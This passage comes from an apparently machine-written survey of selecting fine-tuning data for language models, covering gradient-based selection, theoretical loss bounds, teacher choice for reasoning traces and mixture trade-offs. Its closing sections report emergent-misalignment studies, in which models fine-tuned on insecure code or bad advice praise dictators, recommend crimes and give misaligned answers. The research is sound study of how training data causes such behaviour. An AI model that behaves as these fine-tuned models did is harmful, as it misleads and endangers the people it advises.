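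Nayak and colleagues then compared selection algorithms, using LESS gradients throughout. Round-robin tended to do best at small budgets. Unbalanced optimal transport and KNN-KDE did better at large ones, and unbalanced transport gave the lowest query loss on three of the five tasks. Doubly greedy selection did worse than the others on three tasks, probably because it chose examples close to only some of the queries.

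Much smaller models can also supply the gradients. At larger budgets, gradients from some of these models produced better training sets for Llama-2-7B than its own gradients did on three of the five tasks. Two models with 135 million parameters matched or beat random selection on every task, but Pythia-160M did no better than random selection on several. A good selection therefore doesn't always require gradients from the model being trained, though it isn't clear how to tell in advance which small model will work.

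### Newer models and a different pool

Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. LESS distance still predicted query loss, but it predicted BBH and HumanEval scores less well for SmolLM3 and Qwen3, which had both been trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size. LESS with round-robin remained the best of the three representations on most tasks.

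Selection improves results less when the pretrained model is already strong. At 10,000 examples, LESS beat random selection on all five tests with Qwen3-4B, but only by 0.3 to 1.9 points. In the original zero-shot test on MMLU-Pro, the untuned Qwen3-4B beat every fine-tuned version. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the pool lacked suitable examples, or that test material had leaked into the model's pretraining data.

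They then replaced the pool with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection that builds on Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 and has more material on mathematics, code and exact instruction following. LESS distance still predicted query loss, and often test score too. But RDS+ and embeddings now matched or beat LESS on BBH, HumanEval and GSM8K, and LESS kept a consistent advantage only on TyDiQA. Unlike before, no selection algorithm was consistently best at small or large budgets.

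Random selection from Dolci Instruct was competitive at larger budgets. The pool is carefully curated, so even a random subset may contain plenty of useful examples.

### A bound on test loss

Nayak and colleagues argue that these selection algorithms are different ways of making the training subset resemble the query set. They measure the resemblance with the 1-Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the average distance that probability mass moves in the optimal transport from one set to the other.

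In the earlier example with two queries, doubly greedy selection chose A and B. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the best matching pairs A with query 1 (0.10) and B with query 2 (0.95), for an average distance of 0.525. Round-robin chose A and D, whose average distance is (0.10 + 0.35)/2 = 0.225, the lowest for any pair in the table.

The first theorem bounds the average test loss $L_T$ after training on a subset $S$. Let $Q$ be the query set and $T$ the test set, and let $\hat P$ denote the distribution that gives equal probability to every example in a set. Then, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

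$$L_T(\theta_S) \le W_1(\hat P_S, \hat P_Q) + W_1(\hat P_Q, \hat P_T) + L_S(\theta_S) + \zeta \sqrt{\frac{2}{c'} \log\frac{1}{\delta}} + \tilde\lambda$$

The terms are, in order:

- the distance from the subset to the queries;
- the distance from the queries to the test;
- the loss that remains on the training subset;
- an allowance for small samples, where $c'$ is a constant below $\sqrt{2}$ and $\zeta = 1/\sqrt{k} + 2/\sqrt{M} + 1/\sqrt{n}$ for $k$ training examples, $M$ queries and $n$ test examples;
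- the lowest combined loss on all three sets that any model trained on $k$ examples from the pool can reach, counting the queries twice.

The proof twice applies a known result about moving from one dataset to another, first to bound the test loss by the query loss and then to bound the query loss by the training loss. Each step adds a distance, a sampling allowance and a combined loss to the bound. The queries count twice because they are used in both steps.

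Making the subset more like the queries lowers the first term. Nayak and colleagues write that only this term depends directly on the choice of subset, but the training loss $L_S(\theta_S)$ and $\tilde\lambda$ also depend on that choice. They acknowledge that a subset can be close to the queries and still contain contradictory or wrong answers. The bound improves only if the other two terms together rise by less than the first term falls.

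The sampling allowance is large with so few queries. For GSM8K, with 8 queries, 1,319 test problems and a budget of 10,000, it is about 1.5 at 90% confidence, while a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.69. Selecting better training examples can't reduce this allowance, because nearly all of it comes from the number of queries.

### A bound on the advantage over random selection

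The second theorem compares a random subset with $S^*_W$, the subset of $k$ examples closest to the queries in Wasserstein distance. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between two examples in the pool $D$, and $d$ the number of dimensions in the representation. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

$$L_T(\theta_{\text{random}}) - L_T(\theta_{S^*_W}) \le C_\star \left( C_d\, \Delta\, k^{-1/d} + \Delta \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2k}} + W_1(\hat P_D, \hat P_Q) + W_1(\hat P_{S^*_W}, \hat P_Q) \right)$$

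The left side is the advantage of the closest subset over the random one. On the right, $C_d$ depends only on the dimension, and $C_\star$ on how strongly training and test loss respond to changes in the data. The proof first shows that training sets close to each other produce models with similar test losses. It then bounds the distance between the random and closest subsets by the sum of three distances: from the random subset to the pool, from the pool to the queries, and from the queries to the closest subset.

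The first two terms in the brackets shrink as the budget grows, because a larger random sample resembles the pool more closely. Nayak and colleagues suggest this is why the advantage of targeted selection shrinks. But LESS vectors have 8,192 dimensions, and raising $k$ from 500 to 10,000 lowers $k^{-1/8192}$ by less than 0.04%. If the data effectively varied in only ten dimensions, the same change would lower $k^{-1/10}$ by 26%. Nayak and colleagues note that the effective dimension may be much lower than 8,192, but don't measure it.

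The other two terms don't necessarily shrink as the budget grows. The distance from the pool to the queries doesn't depend on the budget. The distance from the closest subset to the queries can grow with the budget, because a larger subset has to include examples farther away. When the budget covers the whole pool, the closest subset is the pool, so the two distances are equal. So the bound can rise with the budget even while the real advantage falls.

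Nayak and colleagues compare the second theorem with their measured losses on MMLU-Pro, where the gap between random selection and LESS does shrink. They shifted the curves to start at the same point, which makes the rates of decline easier to compare but hides the size of the gaps. The comparison also uses only one LESS seed.

Fine-tuning a language model breaks several assumptions behind the theorems:

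| Assumption | Theorem | Fine-tuning a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The loss has an upper limit, is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality | Test loss | Cross-entropy has none of these properties |
| The training subset is an independent random sample from some distribution | Test loss | The rule chooses examples because they are close to the queries |
| The query set is larger than a threshold that grows exponentially with the dimension | Test loss | The tasks have 8 to 81 queries |
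| Training finds the lowest possible loss on the subset | Both | Training stops after two passes |
| The training loss is strongly convex, so it has a single minimum | Advantage over random | A neural network's loss is not convex and can have many minima |
| Similar examples have similar gradients | Advantage over random | Changing one digit may barely move an embedding but can change the gradient a lot |

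The threshold on the number of queries is far too high to reach in practice. At 90% confidence and 8,192 dimensions, it exceeds $10^{10{,}000}$ times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

The assumption about similar gradients may explain why LESS predicts query loss better than the other representations. LESS compares gradients directly, so training on examples that it places close together should change the model in similar ways, at least near the checkpoints where the gradients were computed. Examples with similar hidden states or embeddings may not have similar gradients. The first theorem can't explain the difference, because it applies equally to any representation.

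Even if every assumption held, an upper bound couldn't show which subset is better. One subset might have a bound of 2.0 and a true loss of 1.5, while another has a bound of 3.0 and a true loss of 1.0. An upper limit on the advantage over random selection also leaves open that there is no advantage, or that random selection does better. Both theorems are about loss, so neither can explain why embeddings beat LESS on four tests despite their higher query loss.

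## Fit between the examples and the model being trained

An example's fit with a model is how much that model gains from training on it. For example, the earlier question about a 9:40 train and a 25-minute walk could have two correct solutions. One explains in words that 25 minutes before 9:40 is 9:15. The other converts the time to minutes since midnight, works out 580 − 25 = 555, and converts back. A grader would give both full marks for quality. But a model pretrained mostly on everyday prose might have an average loss of 0.4 per token on the first solution and 1.5 on the second, while a model pretrained mostly on code might have the reverse. If familiar answers are easier to learn from, as people claim, the two models should train on different solutions.

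Difficulty, like fit, varies from model to model, and both are often measured by the model's loss. Difficulty rules compare different problems and usually keep those with high loss, while fit rules compare different answers to one problem and usually keep the answer with low loss. A developer can therefore want both hard problems and familiar answers.

### Reasoning traces and three projects from 2025

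Reasoning traces are well suited to studying fit because one problem can have many correct traces that differ in length, order and amount of checking. Three projects from 2025 established the usual way to choose among them.

For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues collected about 59,000 questions, used one of Google's Gemini models to generate a reasoning trace for each, and selected 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and diversity. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on these scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 36.7% when trained on 1,000 random examples and 53.3% when trained on all 59,000. The test has 30 problems, so the model trained on the selected examples solved four more than the one trained on random examples and one fewer than the one trained on the full set. The better-known score of 56.7% also depends on extending the model's reasoning at test time.

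LIMO, by Ye and colleagues, used 817 hard problems with carefully explained solutions. A Qwen2.5 model trained on them scored about 57%, while an older Qwen1.5 model of equal size scored only about 10% on the same test. Since both models were trained on the same examples, the difference must come from the models themselves.

OpenThoughts, by Guha and colleagues, worked at a larger scale. *From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenThoughts' mathematics set began with 192,000 problems and kept 89,000, with traces from DeepSeek-R1. A later version grew to 1.2 million examples. In the experiments behind that version, the smaller QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 did better on the tests. Taking up to 16 traces per problem helped, but removing traces with wrong answers brought no clear gain.

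### Answers the student already finds likely

GRAPE, a method from Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, turns fit into a selection rule. For each instruction $x$, it gathers several good answers $y^1, \dots, y^J$ and keeps the one to which the pretrained student, with parameters $\theta_0$, gives the highest average log-probability per token:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \frac{1}{|y^j|} \sum_{t} \log p_{\theta_0}(y^j_t \mid x, y^j_{<t})$$

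Averaging the loss over tokens prevents a bias towards short answers. A 50-token answer with a loss of 0.7 per token has a total loss of 35, and a 100-token answer with a loss of 0.4 per token has a total of 40, so ranking by total probability would select the 50-token answer even though it is less familiar to the model. Selecting by average loss takes one forward pass per answer. The argument for it is that fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so unfamiliar answers can distort what the model has already learned without replacing it.

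Zhang and colleagues first tested GRAPE on about 80,800 problems in coding, mathematics and logic. Six models wrote extra solutions, and a filter checked the final answers. The table shows each student's average over nine test scores.

| Student | Original solutions | Solutions from the strongest teacher | Three times as many random solutions | GRAPE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
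| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

Solutions from the strongest teacher, Llama-3.1-405B, beat the original ones for only one of the four students. This comparison did not include a random selection of the same size, but a second experiment did. That experiment used 350,400 instructions from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 training data, each with at least two answers, and varied only which answer the student was trained on.

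| Student | Least likely answer | Random answer | Most likely answer (GRAPE) | All answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 34.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5 | 28.1 | 31.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 44.8 |

Scores rise with likelihood for all three students. A third of each average comes from AlpacaEval, where the judge's preferences could affect the score, but without AlpacaEval, GRAPE still beats random selection by 3.2, 3.9 and 1.3 points. GRAPE also helped when one model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote all ten candidate answers to each instruction, so its benefit doesn't come only from choosing between teachers.

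The main experiments don show whether fit to the particular model matters, because each model trained only on answers it had selected itself. Language models largely agree about which text is likely, so GRAPE may be finding clear, conventional answers that would help any model. Training one model on another's selections would test this. If fit to the particular model matters, each model should do best on its own selections.

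### Too familiar

Familiar data can't always be best, because an answer that the student already predicts perfectly has zero loss and zero gradient. The same problem appears, in a weaker form, when a model trains on unfiltered samples of its own answers. Averaged over those samples, the gradient of the log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

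When a model is trained on its own answers without any selection, the updates towards different answers cancel on average, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. Its own answers can teach it something only if someone selects among them, for instance by keeping the correct ones, as He and colleagues did for compute-responsive problems.

Zhang and colleagues came close to this limit in a further test. They fine-tuned a copy of each student, had the copy write solutions, and trained a fresh student on those. Average scores were lower than with the original solutions, falling from 32.7 to 28.4 for Mistral-7B, from 36.8 to 29.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 20.3 to 15.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety. The copies were also worse at solving problems than the models that wrote the original solutions, which may have mattered as much.

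So likelihood is a sensible way to choose among answers that already contain something new. GRAPE gets this new content from candidates written by other models, and would lose it if the student wrote them all.

### Choosing a teacher

Generating long traces is expensive, so developers often pick one teacher for the whole dataset. The model with the best test scores can be the wrong choice. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had three teachers answer the same questions about long documents and trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model on each set of answers. They tested the resulting models on CL-bench, whose 1,899 tasks require a model to apply the rules and facts in a document. The Qwen model scored 13.7 before this training.

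| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's median reasoning tokens | Student's median reasoning tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |

Kimi, the strongest teacher, produced the weakest student. That student trailed the next weakest by only 0.1 points, or about two tasks, but its three-point gap to the Qwen-taught student matters more. Each student closely matched its teacher's reasoning length, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the Kimi-taught student learned to reason briefly but not to reach correct answers in so few words. In one task, the model plays a grumpy neighbour who must refuse personal questions. The Kimi-taught student reasoned for 155 tokens and overlooked that rule, while the Qwen-taught student used 408 tokens, went through the rules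 and followed it.

The best teacher here also belongs to the same model family as the student, so familiarity and length could each explain its success. A later experiment in the same paper supports the length explanation. After reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good answers, the Qwen-taught student scored 24.6. With a penalty on long reasoning, its median reasoning length fell to 4,012 tokens and its score to 20.9, both close to the Kimi-taught student's. Reinforcement learning also nearly erased the gap between the GLM-taught and Qwen-taught students on CL-bench (24.5 and 24.6), so a poor choice of teacher may matter less when a long stage of reinforcement learning follows.

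GRACE, a score from *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi et al., 2025), is meant to predict the best teacher from the student's gradients on a sample of each teacher's answers. In Jin and colleagues' summary, the method splits the sample and measures the size of the gradients in one part, giving less weight to directions that are common in the other. Suppose the average squared gradient in the other part is 4 along one direction and 1 along a second. A gradient of (2, 0) then counts as 2²/4 = 1, and a gradient of (0, 2) as 2²/1 = 4. A lower total is better because it indicates that the teacher's answers require modest changes from the student and that the sample covers the needed directions well. Size alone would be a poor guide, since gradients are smallest for answers that teach nothing. On GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, the score correlated strongly with the trained students' results.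 It doesn't need the teacher's token probabilities, which many companies withhold.

Jin and colleagues propose a test that takes even less computation. They ask each teacher to explain a problem in its own words, and measure the untrained student's average loss on the first 100 tokens of the explanation. The content is nearly the same for every teacher, so the loss should mostly reflect wording. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each teacher's solutions to the same 1,000 mathematics problems. Students did better with teachers whose restatements had a lower loss. The scores varied enormously:

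| Teacher | Student's average on four mathematics tests | Loss on the start of the teacher's actual reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| QwQ-32B | 43.6 | 1.30 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 37.3 | 1.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 34.4 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 24.9 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 14.7 | 1.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5 | 1.77 |

The last column doesn't predict the scores; its rank correlation with them is about −0.09. Some teachers start solving at once while others first restate the problem, so the opening tokens of their traces aren't comparable. Jin and colleagues go further and argue that choosing reasoning steps by low loss is harmful because it discards the unexpected steps that a student most needs to see. That is plausible, but they didn't train a student on steps chosen this way.

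With only six teachers, the restatement test's success could be partly luck. Solutions were also cut off at 16,384 tokens, so a teacher that writes very long traces may have supplied many unfinished ones. Qwen3.6-27B was the second-worst teacher in the table even though it is from the student's own family, so a shared family does not guarantee a good teacher.

Jin and colleagues combine this choice of teacher with a preference for hard problems, which they identify by high loss under a slightly altered student. Training on their 5,000 examples worked as well as training on the 89,000 in the OpenThoughts mathematics set. But QwQ-32B generated their traces and DeepSeek-R1 generated the OpenThoughts traces, so some of the reduction in examples comes from the teacher rather than the choice of problems.

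### The same answers with different reasoning

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) separates the final answer from the reasoning that leads to it. Wang trained a Qwen model to reconstruct Qwen3.8-Max's reasoning from a conversation and its answer, alongside a second model that learned to spot the reconstructions. The first model then wrote Qwen-style reasoning for answers from other companies' systems. The student model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, was trained on 5,000 steps from coding sessions.

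| Reasoning | Answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| Rewritten in Qwen style | Claude Fable 5 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Reconstructed by an older method | GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| Rewritten in Qwen style | GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 | 24.6 |

Changing the reasoning while keeping the GPT answers fixed moved the scores by more than 50 points. The older method's traces often restated the answer instead of deriving it, and the student trained on them repeated itself endlessly. So this comparison mostly shows how much bad reasoning can harm the student.

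Comparing the two rows with Claude answers is a fairer test of style, and the gap between them is much smaller. On HumanEval+, it is six problems. Wang ran each condition once, and the score of the student trained on Claude's own reasoning fell from 66.5 to 33.5 and then rose to 64.6 during training. On MBPP+, the Qwen-style reasoning led at all five checkpoints, which is better evidence than the HumanEval+ gap.

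Familiarity alone can't explain the last row, where genuine Qwen reasoning with Qwen answers did far worse than Claude's reasoning, even though the student was also a Qwen model. Wang suspects that models trained on the output of an already distilled model tend to get stuck in loops. The rewritten traces also differ from the originals in more than style. They were written with the answer already known, so they may contain fewer dead ends. Wang acknowledges that the comparisons don't isolate the effect of a model family's style.

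### The first steps after a mistake

Selecting reasoning steps for low loss can help when the comparison is narrow enough. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and Shen, 2026), the student attempts each problem five times, and the method picks one of the wrong attempts. A teacher keeps the part before the first error and writes five different corrections. Among the corrections with right answers, the method keeps the one whose first eight sentences have the highest average log-probability under the student.

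They score only the opening because later sentences are easy to predict once the reasoning has been corrected. Suppose correction A has an average loss of 1.0 over its first eight sentences and 0.2 over the next 24, while B has 0.5 and 0.4. If all sentences are equally long, the overall averages are 0.400 for A and 0.425 for B. Scoring the whole text would therefore favor A, although its crucial first steps are much harder for the student to reproduce.

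The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems, with one training example per problem.

| Training solution | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teacher's own solution | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| Random correct correction | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| Correction with the most likely opening | 79.0 | 80.0 |

On Llama, scoring the whole correction gave 77.3, and windows of two or four sentences did no better. Zhu and colleagues appear to have chosen the eight-sentence window by its results on these same tests, so its score of 79.0 is probably slightly too high. Tailoring the teacher's instructions to the student's pattern of errors had a larger effect, as the average fell to 72.9 with one uniform instruction.

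This result is consistent with the near-zero correlation across teachers. Every candidate here corrects the same mistake, comes from the same teacher and reaches the right answer, so low loss is some indication of how easily the student can follow it. When traces come from different teachers, low loss can just as well result from a trace beginning with filler.

### Variety before reinforcement learning

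Choosing the most likely trace for every problem may leave a dataset full of similar reasoning, and that could be costly if reinforcement learning comes next. In the common group-relative form, the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group's average. If all attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to favour. With $G$ independent attempts and a success probability of $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

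$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1 - p)^G$$

Two models can have the same accuracy but very different chances to learn. With eight attempts per problem, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest gets no mixed groups, meaning groups with both correct and incorrect attempts. A model with $p = 0.5$ on every problem gets them 99% of the time.

In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) select solutions directly for variety. They use fixed rules to label the steps in each correct solution and represent the steps' frequency, order and transitions as a vector. They then cluster these vectors and, within each cluster, repeatedly add the solution farthest from those already chosen. For comparison, they built sets of similar solutions from one dense region of the same pool, and gave the models trained on each kind of set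 the same reinforcement learning.

When a single Qwen3 model had written every solution, training on the diverse set instead of the narrow one raised the share of competition problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 3.4 to 6.2 percentage points. In a larger experiment on puzzles with OLMo3-7B, the model trained on the diverse set solved 1,133 questions that the model trained on the narrow set missed, while the reverse was true of only 53. These margins overstate the benefit of the method, since nobody would choose a deliberately narrow set. On three public collections, the method's relative gains over random selection and several other rules ranged from 1.2% to 10.8%.

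The evidence for the proposed explanation is weaker. Before reinforcement learning, the diverse student was slightly less accurate than the other student but had mixed results on more of the 64 sampled problems, 35 (54.7%) compared with 30 (46.9%). Still, the finding matters for every comparison in which training stops after fine-tuning, because the set that looks best at that point may not be the best start for the next stage.

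### Whether another model can do the choosing

If fit depends on the model being trained, a proxy model should choose examples badly for it. *Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea with models that take both images and text. The method updates the target model once on a batch of examples and records each example's gain, $g = \log(\ell^0/\ell^1)$, where $\ell^0$ and $\ell^1$ are its loss before and after the update. A small network learns to predict which examples have larger gains. The method then selects examples using the sum of this prediction, a quality grade, and a bonus for being unlike the examples already chosen.

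They then took the measurements on a proxy, the same model after training on a random 5% of the pool. The scores below are averages, scaled so that training on all the data scores 100.

| Budget | Random | Measured on the proxy | Measured on the original model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 93.0 | 93.2 | 100.8 |
| 10% | 95.3 | 97.8 | 102.6 |
| 15% | 93.8 | 101.7 | 102.7 |

Selecting data with even this closely related model worked no better than random selection at the smallest budget, though it nearly caught up at the largest. Sun and colleagues didn't test a smaller or unrelated model here, so it's still unclear whether one could select data well.

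It is also hard to reconcile with LESS, which benefits from a similar 5% warm-up. But LESS measures relevance to a target task, while Data-DPO selects examples that the model learns quickly, and these will be different for a checkpoint that has already learned the common formats. Relevance seems to transfer better between models, as the RDS+ results of Ivison and colleagues suggest.

Speed of learning was also a poor criterion by itself. At the 10% budget, selecting only by predicted gain scored 92.3, three points below random selection, because the chosen examples clustered in a narrow, easy region. Selecting by quality and diversity scored 100.2, and adding predicted gain raised the score to 102.6. Most of the improvement over random selection therefore came from quality and diversity, which don't depend on how the student responds to training.

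## Choosing data for several aims, including safe conduct

Most of the comparisons so far use one test, or a plain average of several, to judge a training set. But a general assistant needs many skills, and data that improve one can weaken another. Which subset is best therefore depends on how much each skill counts.

### Weights and minimum scores

Suppose three subsets of equal size produce models with the following scores. The numbers are invented.

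| Subset | Mathematics | Instruction following |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 70 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 65 |
| C | 66 | 55 |

Let $w$ be the weight on mathematics and $1 - w$ the weight on instruction following. A then scores $50 + 20w$ overall and B scores $65 - 5w$, so A beats B only when $w$ is above 0.6. C scores $55 + 11w$, which is never the highest of the three, so no value of $w$ selects it. But C is the right choice if the developer wants the best mathematics from a model that scores at least 54 on instruction following. For safe conduct, a minimum score seems more suitable than a weight, since few developers would accept dangerous advice in exchange for a few points in mathematics.

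A plain average also weights each aim by its number of tests. If six tests cover mathematics and two cover instruction following, mathematics gets 75% of the weight, which favours A. Selection algorithms can introduce similar weights. If a developer put the 81 queries for BBH and the eight for GSM8K in one list, round-robin selection would give BBH about ten times as many examples as GSM8K.

### Mixture proportions in practice

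Developers usually set the proportions by trial, training candidate models on different mixtures and comparing them. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes this process for an open 7-billion-parameter model aimed at mathematics and web search. The team varied the shares of mathematics, code, dialogue and instruction following. Too large a share of long reasoning traces made the model wordy and worse at following instructions, so the team adjusted the shares of long reasoning, direct answers and instruction data until it found a balance. It also filtered the reasoning examples, keeping 1,307,175 of 2,268,178 (58%).

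A smaller amount of reasoning data may improve instruction following. The team took an earlier version trained only on direct answers and retrained it on a mixture of direct answers and reasoning traces. With visible reasoning switched off, its IFEval score rose from 72.6 to 78.0, and it solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems instead of 3. Its score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, fell from 73.8 to 66.5. The mixture may not explain all of these changes, because the two versions may also differ in the amount of training and other settings.

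The team also compared three levels of filtering, starting from the same model each time. MBPP+ is another set of short Python problems.

| Test | Minimal filtering (2.08 million examples) | Broader filtering (1.83 million) | Strictest filtering (1.15 million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IFEval | 72.6 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| MATH-500 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| BBH | 58.5 | 65.1 | 68.6 |
| MMLU | 72.6 | 70.6 | 71.5 |
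| HumanEval+ | 73.8 | 65.0 | 67.6 |
| MBPP+ | 55.0 | 58.4 | 57.9 |
| Average | 67.8 | 68.0 | 68.8 |

The ZGCM Team concludes that quality matters more than volume. The strictest filter has the highest average, but its entire lead comes from BBH. Without BBH, minimal filtering averages 69.6 and the strictest filtering 68.9. Even "coding" is too broad an aim to decide which filter to use, because strict filtering lowered HumanEval+ by six points and raised MBPP+ by three. All six tests measure skill, so they can't show whether filtering changed how safely the model behaves.

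### Stating the aim in words

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Instruction Data Selection*, let the developer describe the aim in plain language. One request asks for mathematics with rigorous step-by-step solutions and answers that can be checked. Their system, DataMaster, then has a language model configure four stages:

1. If the pool covers several subjects, the system groups examples by meaning and keeps the groups that match the request.
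2. The model inspects the data and writes filtering rules, such as length limits and banned phrases.
3. It sets weights for four measurements of the model to be trained, and the system keeps the examples with the highest weighted scores.
4. It writes a grading rubric, grades the remaining examples from 1 to 5 on each item, and keeps the best.

The third stage weights four measurements: the loss on the answer, the model's uncertainty about each next token, the difference in meaning between the model's own answer and the pool's, and how little one training step on the example changes the model. The weights, in that order, were 0.05, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.35 for one mathematics pool. For science they were 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, which puts more emphasis on what the model does not yet know.

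Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested DataMaster on 18 combinations of three models and six single-subject pools, choosing 10,000 examples in each. DataMaster beat random selection in all 18, by 3.5 to 9.9 points, and beat the best of five published rules in 16. It also beat training on the full pool in 12. On pools of mixed subjects, it led Claude Code, a general agent that received the same requests, by only 0.04 to 1.34 points. They ran each setting with a single seed, so the smaller margins could be noise.

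A request in words doesn't specify the weights, so in this system a language model chooses them. Each request in the experiments names one subject, so the experiments don't test how well the system would balance two competing aims.

The default rules also affect conduct. The second stage drops answers that contain phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Such answers are mostly useless in a mathematics set, but some of them teach a general assistant when to decline. The language model can override this default, and the final grader is instructed to give harmful content low scores. The medical request also specifies removing unsafe answers, but the two medical tests are multiple-choice exams, which can't measure whether the trained model gives safer advice.

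### Narrow data, broad changes in behaviour

Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can weaken a model's refusals, and training on a narrow set of bad examples can change how a model behaves on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this second effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes their experiment, in which a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. It gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect on unrelated questions largely disappeared.

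A rule that scored only the code would give both versions the same score, and one that scored the whole example could distinguish them only if the score depended on why the user wanted the code.

How far a trait spreads is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on answers that were either unsafe or excessively flattering. They varied the training settings and measured how often each trait appeared inside and outside the training subject. The two rates, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$, approximately follow a line:

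$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With invented values of $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to 50%.

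The line explained at least 90% of the variation in all 14 pairs of subjects. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median $R^2$ of 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Changing the weight decay or the size of the LoRA weights barely affected the slope. In all ten pairs for unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training only the first three. This method can save developers some testing, but it doesn't help them choose examples, because it needs a trained model and a line already fitted for that pair of subjects.

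*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen datasets on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and reports that models with equal overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. Safe conduct therefore also involves several aims, and a single average can hide differences among them, just as an average of skills can.

### Which examples cause the change

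In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) traced emergent misalignment to individual training examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions, most of them on other subjects. A judge model rated about 45% of its answers as misaligned, up from under 5% before fine-tuning. They used influence functions to estimate how much each example contributed to the misalignment, removed a fifth of the data and retrained the model, with 12 runs for each filtering method. For comparison, they filtered the data with WildGuard, a safety classifier that reads only the text.

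| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---:|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

All of the examples contain bad advice, but some have much more influence than others, and the text-based score captured only part of that difference. In another test, where half of the advice was good, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, and filtering by its scores did change the misalignment rate substantially. Reading the text therefore seems adequate for removing plainly bad advice from a mixed pool, but much weaker for ranking examples that are all bad. An example's loss and length, which many difficulty and length rules rely on, also predicted its influence poorly.

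Influence has practical limits as well. Paulo and colleagues computed it from the misaligned model's own answers, so a developer would first have to train the model they want to avoid. The scores also depend on the model, and the effect was generally smaller when they filtered OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models.

The form of a training example may matter as much as its subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traces the internal features behind emergent misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written instructions and answers with the same content did. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the model's phrasing. Either way, a filter for dark themes could discard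 harmless fiction and still miss what makes the dangerous examples effective.

### Traits passed on through unrelated text

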